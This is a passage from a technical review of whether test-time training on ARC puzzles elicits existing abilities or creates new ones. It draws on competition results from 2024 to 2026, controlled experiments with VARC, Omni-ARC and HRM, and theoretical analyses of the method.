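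To show that adaptation was necessary, the organisers claimed that no system predicting grids with frozen weights scored above 11%. That figure is too low. Their own leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set with direct prompting, and one of Cole and Osman's models reached 18% on the private set without weight updates. Retrained models still scored much higher than frozen ones in 2024, but the gap doesn't show whether retraining recombines old operations or creates new ones.

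Cole and Osman provide the best evidence that test-time training helps on hidden puzzles, because they tested the same models on the private set with and without it. ARC Prize published no such comparison for the joint entry. Cole and Osman used LongT5, a Google language model designed for long inputs, and had two hours of computing time for all 100 puzzles.

| Model | Prompting only | With voting | With voting and test-time training |
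|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, all training data | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Small, about 10% of the data | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Large, about 10% of the data | 10 | 18 | 26 |

Voting was the same in the last two columns, so the rise from 13 to 39 comes from the weight updates. A gain of 26 puzzles out of 100 is far too large to be chance, and these puzzles were not public, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that test-time training works only on leaked puzzles. Cole and Osman report that a more heavily trained version later reached 58%, though the organisers list their team, MindsAI, at 55.5% during the 2024 competition.

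The large model was better than the base model before test-time training and worse after it. If the training only brought out existing ability, the stronger model should have kept its lead. Cole and Osman suggest that long practice on ARC-like puzzles moves basic habits, such as checking a rule against every example, into the network's early layers, which would leave later layers free to form new features at test time. But a model with more ARC-like practice would also be expected to gain more if the gains came from benchmark-specific fitting. The evidence for the reversal is also weak, because the difference between 39 and 26 is about two standard errors and larger models get through less training in two hours.

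Their argument for new abstractions depends on how a solver first looks at a puzzle. In one of their examples, the answer is the colour of the only line that doesn't cross another. If the thinnest line happens to be the right one in the first few examples, a solver might start by looking for that and overlook the crossings. More thought won't help if the solver has discarded the relevant details. Training on a hidden demonstration pair exposes the mistake and changes the weights, so the model reads the grids differently from the start.

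This is a plausible explanation of why weight updates could succeed where a single pass through the prompt fails. But the example doesn't require a new abstraction. A model that already represents both thickness and crossing only has to switch from one to the other, which would be elicitation.

Franzen and colleagues favour elicitation more openly, arguing that language models often have the "latent capacities" to solve ARC and need the right conditions to express them. On the public set, test-time training raised their best model from 18.3% to 44.5%. Better sampling, search and selection then raised it to 71.6% with no further change to the weights. To choose between candidate answers, they had the model estimate each answer's probability in 16 transformed versions of the puzzle and multiplied the estimates, so an answer had to look plausible in every version.

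The second half of that gain shows that the retrained model could produce many correct answers that it didn't rank first. It doesn't show that the model could have produced them before retraining, which the elicitation account depends on. With the same settings, the system also scored 73.3% on ConceptARC, a separate collection of ARC-style puzzles, so its abilities extend beyond one set of puzzles, though not beyond coloured grids.

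Early commentary from outside the competition was less detailed. In OPIG's *Maybe we should train on our test set?* (2024), a member of an Oxford research group called test-time training "icing on the cake", reasoning that a model can learn only a limited amount from one unlabelled example. This reasoning fits the older work on image recognition better than the MIT method, which trains on several solved examples. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a sixfold improvement for the eight-billion-parameter model, but that figure is for the smallest model.

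### Later scores with and without retraining

In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, and named test-time training as another way to recombine knowledge. OpenAI had trained this version, too, on ARC puzzles, using 75% of the public training set.

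In 2025 the competition moved to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, and test-time training remained the leading method among teams working under the competition's limits. NVARC won with 24.03%, using a system that built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and used a large amount of synthetic data. The ARChitects came second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%, though both had scored above 50% on the original private set a year earlier.

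Commercial models did better without retraining on each puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report 31% on ARC-AGI-2 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with a harness, which is software that organises a model's work. Poetiq's harness had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. NVARC's entry cost about $0.20 per puzzle, so test-time training was still much cheaper.

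The organisers also found signs that the commercial models had learned a lot about the benchmark. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched digits to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a model can now overfit even to hidden puzzles if those puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough. They couldn't measure how much this helped the models. The same concern applies to the 47.5% score, since the format and ideas can be familiar even when the answers are secret.

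In 2025, CompressARC, a network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu with only 76,000 weights, solved 20% of the original evaluation puzzles. It had no pretraining and trained only on the puzzle it had to solve. Such a network has no stored knowledge to elicit, so training on a single puzzle can produce a working rule in at least some cases. However, its designers built some of the symmetries of ARC grids into the network.

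By December 2026 the competition scores were far higher. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and won what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs, the company where Cole and Osman work, came second. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and "test-time adaptation", a term that can include methods with frozen weights, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much test-time training contributed.

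Combining different methods continued to help. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program-search system with no neural network. The system scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set and, combined with NVARC's system, reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it keep notes as it plays. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

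Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, give the clearest example of adaptation with frozen weights. Their harness has the model write a game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. On the public games, this raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.33% to 95.35%.

Scores like these show that a system can adapt to a new problem without changing its weights, by using written reasoning, notes or programs. So the limits of in-context learning that Akyürek and colleagues found don't apply to every model with frozen weights. But we can't use much larger models with different training to determine what happened inside an eight-billion-parameter Llama when its weights changed.

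Chollet and colleagues predicted that test-time training would take a couple of years to reach commercial products because it is harder to deploy than program search. They expected it or a derivative to become popular from 2026. So far the prediction fits the competition better than the commercial models, whose published gains on ARC have come mainly from longer reasoning and better harnesses, though outsiders can't rule out that the companies also use some form of test-time training. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the model but complained that little is known about how it works.

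## Controlled experiments on where the gains come from

ARC scores alone can't show whether a puzzle's rule was new to the model. In several later experiments, researchers had more control over what the model had learned before test-time training.

### New combinations of known operations

Ouellette built 14 training tasks that each use one or two grid operations: flipping the grid, shifting it by one cell or turning every coloured cell green. Seven test tasks combine the same operations in new ways, for example by shifting the grid right and then recolouring it. Each system had three minutes per puzzle.

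The test-time training system was Omni-ARC, Guillermo Barbadillo's entry in the 2024 competition. Like the MIT code, it trains an adapter on each puzzle and then chooses an answer by vote. Omni-ARC normally starts from Qwen2-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. Ouellette discarded the pretrained weights, trained the network from scratch on the 14 tasks and removed augmentations that would have recreated the test tasks. The system solved 10% of the test puzzles.

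Ouellette's own program-search system, GridCoder 2, solved 80%. It runs each program step its network proposes and gives the network the resulting grid before the next proposal. Most of its advantage came from the search, since the same network solved only 10% when it followed its first choice at every step. Ouellette had also designed the programming language, which contained the operations the tasks needed. With an expanded language, GridCoder 2 solved 15 of the 18 ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles whose solutions the language could express, or 1.5% of the full training set.

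To find out why Omni-ARC did so well in the competition, Ouellette then put back the parts that the first experiment had left out.

| Version of Omni-ARC | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Pretrained weights, augmentation and test-time training | 90% |
| Pretrained weights and augmentation only | 50% |
| From scratch, with augmentation and test-time training | 36% |
| From scratch, with test-time training but without those augmentations | 10% |

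Augmentation helped mainly by turning test tasks into training tasks. The training tasks include shifts to the right, up and down, so "shift left" looks new. But flipping both grids of a "shift right" example produces exactly that rule:

```
                 input      output

shift right      1 2 0      0 1 2
both flipped     0 2 1      2 1 0
```

With augmentation, the score on "shift left" rose from 0% to 90%. Rotating another training task produced a second test task, "flip horizontally, then shift right". The score on that task rose from 10% to 70%. These two tasks account for five-sixths of the improvement from augmentation. The MIT pipeline also uses flips and rotations, so some evaluation puzzles that look new may be transformed versions of training puzzles. This part of the experiment favours the explanation that the gains come from benchmark-specific fitting.

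Ouellette mainly concludes that test-time training elicits knowledge the model already has. Pretrained weights made the largest difference, but the pretrained model solved only half the puzzles before training on each one. Ouellette found no substantial evidence that the method could learn new tasks at test time.

The results on tasks 5 and 6 are harder to interpret. Task 5 flips the grid horizontally, shifts it right and flips it vertically. Task 6 turns the coloured cells green and shifts them diagonally, which amounts to one shift up and one to the right. Both combine three operations, while no training task combines more than two. Test-time training raised the share of puzzles the pretrained model solved from 10% to 80% on task 5 and from 0% to 90% on task 6. Augmentation doesn't explain the rise, because applying the same flip or rotation to the input and output of a training task never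 produces either rule.

Perhaps Qwen's pretraining data included similar array manipulations, and training on the puzzle made that knowledge usable. Alternatively, the model may have already known the separate operations and learned to combine them during those three minutes. Because Omni-ARC submits only its most frequent answer, the correct grid may have appeared among its attempts even when it scored 0%.

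The experiment is also small, with seven test tasks, ten puzzles for each and one small model. A network trained on only 14 rules has had little practice inferring rules from examples, whereas the MIT team's fine-tuning data covered 400 rules. The 10% score is therefore weak evidence of what the MIT system can learn.

### Starting from random weights

CompressARC had solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles with no pretraining. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, also trained networks from random weights on one puzzle at a time, and compared them with pretrained versions. They used two small models designed for ARC. VARC has 18 million weights and treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. TRM has seven million weights and refines its answer repeatedly.

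They defined a training budget as

$$B = D \times V \times P$$

where $D$ is the number of demonstration pairs, $V$ the number of rotated, flipped or recoloured variants, and $P$ the average number of times the model sees each variant. For a puzzle with three pairs, the small budget was about 15,300 presentations and the large one about 300,300. They tested each budget with 51 and with 1,001 variants. The table shows the best scores on the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

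| Starting point and budget per puzzle | VARC | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, small budget | 26.1% | 2.4% |
| Random weights, large budget | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| Pretrained weights, large budget | 40.0% | 37.5% |

VARC thus solved 142 puzzles without training on any other puzzle. For each one, training on a few demonstration pairs and their variants produced a rule that worked on a new input. This rules out the strongest version of the elicitation account, in which test-time training can never create a rule the weights did not already contain.

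Pretraining on ARC's 400 training puzzles still helped, raising TRM's best score by about 18 points and VARC's by 4.5 over starting from random weights. Each score comes from a single run, and the best was chosen from 16 settings with pretraining but only four without, so VARC's gain may be slightly inflated. Pretraining on 1,001 variants of each puzzle instead of 51 lowered VARC's score in all eight comparisons.

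Part of VARC's success, like CompressARC's, comes from assumptions in its design. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), who introduced VARC in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, measured how much these assumptions contribute. They gave the network two-dimensional positions, grouped neighbouring cells into patches, and showed it grids at different sizes and places on a larger canvas. Together these changes added 27.7 points, bringing the score to 54.5% with pretraining on both ARC and RE-ARC puzzles. The rotations, flips and recolourings used at test time also give the network information about which changes preserve a puzzle's logic. VARC's results therefore support the view that the gains come from new learning, but they also show how much that learning can depend on design choices that suit coloured grids.

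The MIT system trains far less on each puzzle. It goes through at most 250 practice tasks twice, so even if each task contains several pairs, VARC's large training run presents examples more than a hundred times as often. That run took about half an hour per puzzle on an A100 processor. Llama also receives grids as text, with no built-in representation of two dimensions. VARC's success shows that test-time training can learn a rule almost from scratch, but Llama's much shorter training probably relies more on what the model learned in pretraining.

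Short training may also explain why Ouellette's system scored low when trained from scratch. It could run only about 60 steps per puzzle, or roughly 1,000 examples at its default batch size. Under the small budget, TRM was trained on about 15 times as many examples and still solved only 2.4% of its puzzles when it started from random weights.

### Selecting a rule or changing the network

VARC also allows a more direct test of elicitation. It represents each puzzle by a list of 512 numbers, called a task embedding, which determines which transformation the rest of the network performs. In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) froze the pretrained network and trained only this embedding on each new puzzle. The network can therefore perform only transformations that its weights already support.

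Training the embedding alone, with the rest of the network frozen, solved 17.2% of the public evaluation puzzles. Trying up to eight embeddings per puzzle and applying two in sequence raised that score only to 20.3%. Training the embedding first and then the rest of the network as well solved 55.2%, compared with 53.8% for the original VARC procedure, which trains both at once.

Selecting an existing transformation therefore accounts for about a third of what VARC can solve. The other 38 points needn't all come from new rules, since further training may have corrected near misses. Some of the 17.2% came from very familiar rules. The team found one evaluation puzzle that exactly duplicates a training puzzle.

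In a simpler experiment, each rule moved a single coloured cell up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically, giving 121 possible rules. The researchers trained the network on some of these moves, then froze it and trained only the embedding. This usually produced moves that lay between those in the training set, provided that the set included at least two moves with the same horizontal distance and two with the same vertical distance. They could not get moves beyond that range. For example, when the network had learned to move the cell one place right and three places right, they found no embedding that would make it move the cell four.

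They also tested the version of VARC trained on ARC puzzles on these moves. It solved 19.8% of the puzzles when they trained only the embedding and all of them when they trained the whole network. This is strong evidence that changing the weights gave the pretrained model new abilities that it could not reach by selecting among existing ones, although each of these artificial puzzles had ten demonstration pairs and ARC puzzles usually have about three.

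The same split may not hold for Llama, which has hundreds of times as many weights and far broader pretraining, and so may already contain many more of the necessary operations. A comparable test would freeze Llama's weights and train only a short vector in its prompt.

### Memorised rules and wrong labels

A related question was what produced the score of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights that the Singapore laboratory Sapient released in 2025. Sapient reported 41% on the public evaluation set and credited the model's brain-inspired design. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported 32% on the semi-private set. It also found that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM, so the design explained little of the score.

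Sapient had trained HRM on the demonstration pairs of 960 puzzles, including those of the 400 evaluation puzzles. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time".

HRM's training data left out the test outputs, so even when "memorizing" a puzzle it still had to apply the rule to a new input. The organisers compared the process to writing a program into the network's weights by gradient descent. Their finding therefore favours new learning at test time, helped by augmentation, as the source of the gains. HRM came close to its best score with 300 variants per puzzle and did nearly as well with 30.

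The MIT model has the demonstration pairs in its prompt when it answers a puzzle, but HRM receives only the test input and an identification code for the puzzle. HRM therefore has to store the rule in its weights and can't attempt a puzzle whose code was missing from its training data.

The conclusion about HRM therefore doesn't apply directly to the MIT model, though that model may also store part of a puzzle's rule in its adapter. When Akyürek and colleagues trained the model on single input-output pairs, much as Sapient trained HRM, it still solved 13 more puzzles than the baseline. Storing the rule might explain some of those 13, and voting may explain others.

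If the model learns from the demonstrations, wrong ones should remove the benefit. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, using the MIT recipe and a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights. On 40 ARC puzzles, test-time training raised the score from 2% to 10%, but with wrong demonstration outputs the score stayed at 2%. The difference is only about three puzzles in a single run and could easily be due to chance.

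They found a much clearer effect on List Functions, a set of puzzles in which the model must infer how one list of numbers becomes another. Test-time training on 60 of these puzzles raised accuracy from 35% to 69%, while training on wrong outputs lowered it to 3%. The gain is therefore unlikely to come merely from learning the answer format.

However, the test can't separate new learning from elicitation, because a model that uses the demonstrations to select a stored operation would also make errors if they led it to the wrong one. Training on wrong outputs damaged the model, since accuracy on List Functions fell far below the untrained model's 35%.

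Schwoebel and colleagues also tried to predict the final score from the probability that the untrained model gave to the correct answer. On the elicitation account, this should work reasonably well, because training would mostly amplify answers that were already fairly likely. But a relationship fitted to some kinds of puzzle predicted scores on the others less accurately than guessing their average did. This is only weak evidence against elicitation, because the kinds of puzzle differed greatly and the researchers used single runs.

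### Theories of why test-time training helps

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) propose a mathematical explanation for the gains in *Specialization after Generalization*. A model must represent many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. Under this account, training on examples close to the question lets the model temporarily represent the few relevant concepts more accurately, at the expense of the others.

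In their mathematical model, the correct answer depends on $d_1$ possible concepts, of which only $s$ are active for any one input. The network compresses them into $d_2$ features, with $d_2$ much smaller than $d_1$. In one constructed example, a single linear rule for all inputs has an average squared error of

$$1-\frac{d_2}{d_1}$$

which is nearly as bad as always answering zero. Under further assumptions, a rule fitted to $k$ nearby examples has a squared error of at most the order of

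$$\frac{\sigma^2 s\log(d_1/s)}{k}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels. The total number of concepts now enters only through a logarithm, so a few examples can be enough.

Their experiments with images are consistent with this explanation. Retraining the last layer on each test image's nearest neighbours raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 78.3% to 79.4%. The neighbours came from data the model had already trained on, so the retraining added no new information. On handwritten digits, layers specialised in this way averaged only 36.4% on the full test set, compared with 98.6% for the general model, which shows how much accuracy they had lost on other images.

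This theory favours elicitation, since it holds that the model makes better use of concepts it already has. But the image experiments changed only the last layer, so they couldn't have produced new features in lower layers. The demonstration pairs of an ARC puzzle also contain new information. Hübotter and colleagues found smaller gains in larger models, but the results for the three model sizes in the MIT paper don't clearly follow that trend.

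Two other theories leave more room for new learning. Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analysed a one-layer linear transformer that takes a single gradient step. It has to infer a linear rule in $d$ dimensions from $n$ examples in the prompt and $k$ practice examples. Without noise, and with all directions equally likely, the step removes approximately this share of the error:

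$$\frac{k}{k+d}\left(\frac{d}{n+d}\right)^2$$

The benefit of test-time training grows with the number of practice examples and shrinks as the prompt provides more examples. Gozeten and colleagues also show that pretrained weights are the better starting point when practice examples are few, but that starting from zero is better when there are enough. ARC seems closer to having few examples, because rotated and recoloured copies of three pairs contain much less information than the same number of independent examples.

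Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025), in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions*, studied curved functions of the form $y=\sigma(\langle\beta,x\rangle)$, plus noise. Here $\beta$ is the direction in the data that affects $y$, $\sigma$ is the shape of the curve, and both change from task to task. In-context learning alone has difficulty adapting to a new curve, but they prove that a one-layer transformer can learn both the direction and the curve through test-time training, with an error that approaches the noise level as the number of examples and the width of the network grow.

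This result supports new learning as the source of the gains, but it requires far more examples than the three or so in an ARC puzzle. The final predictor in Kuwataka and Suzuki's proof also does not use the examples in the prompt, whereas the MIT model did much worse when trained without them.
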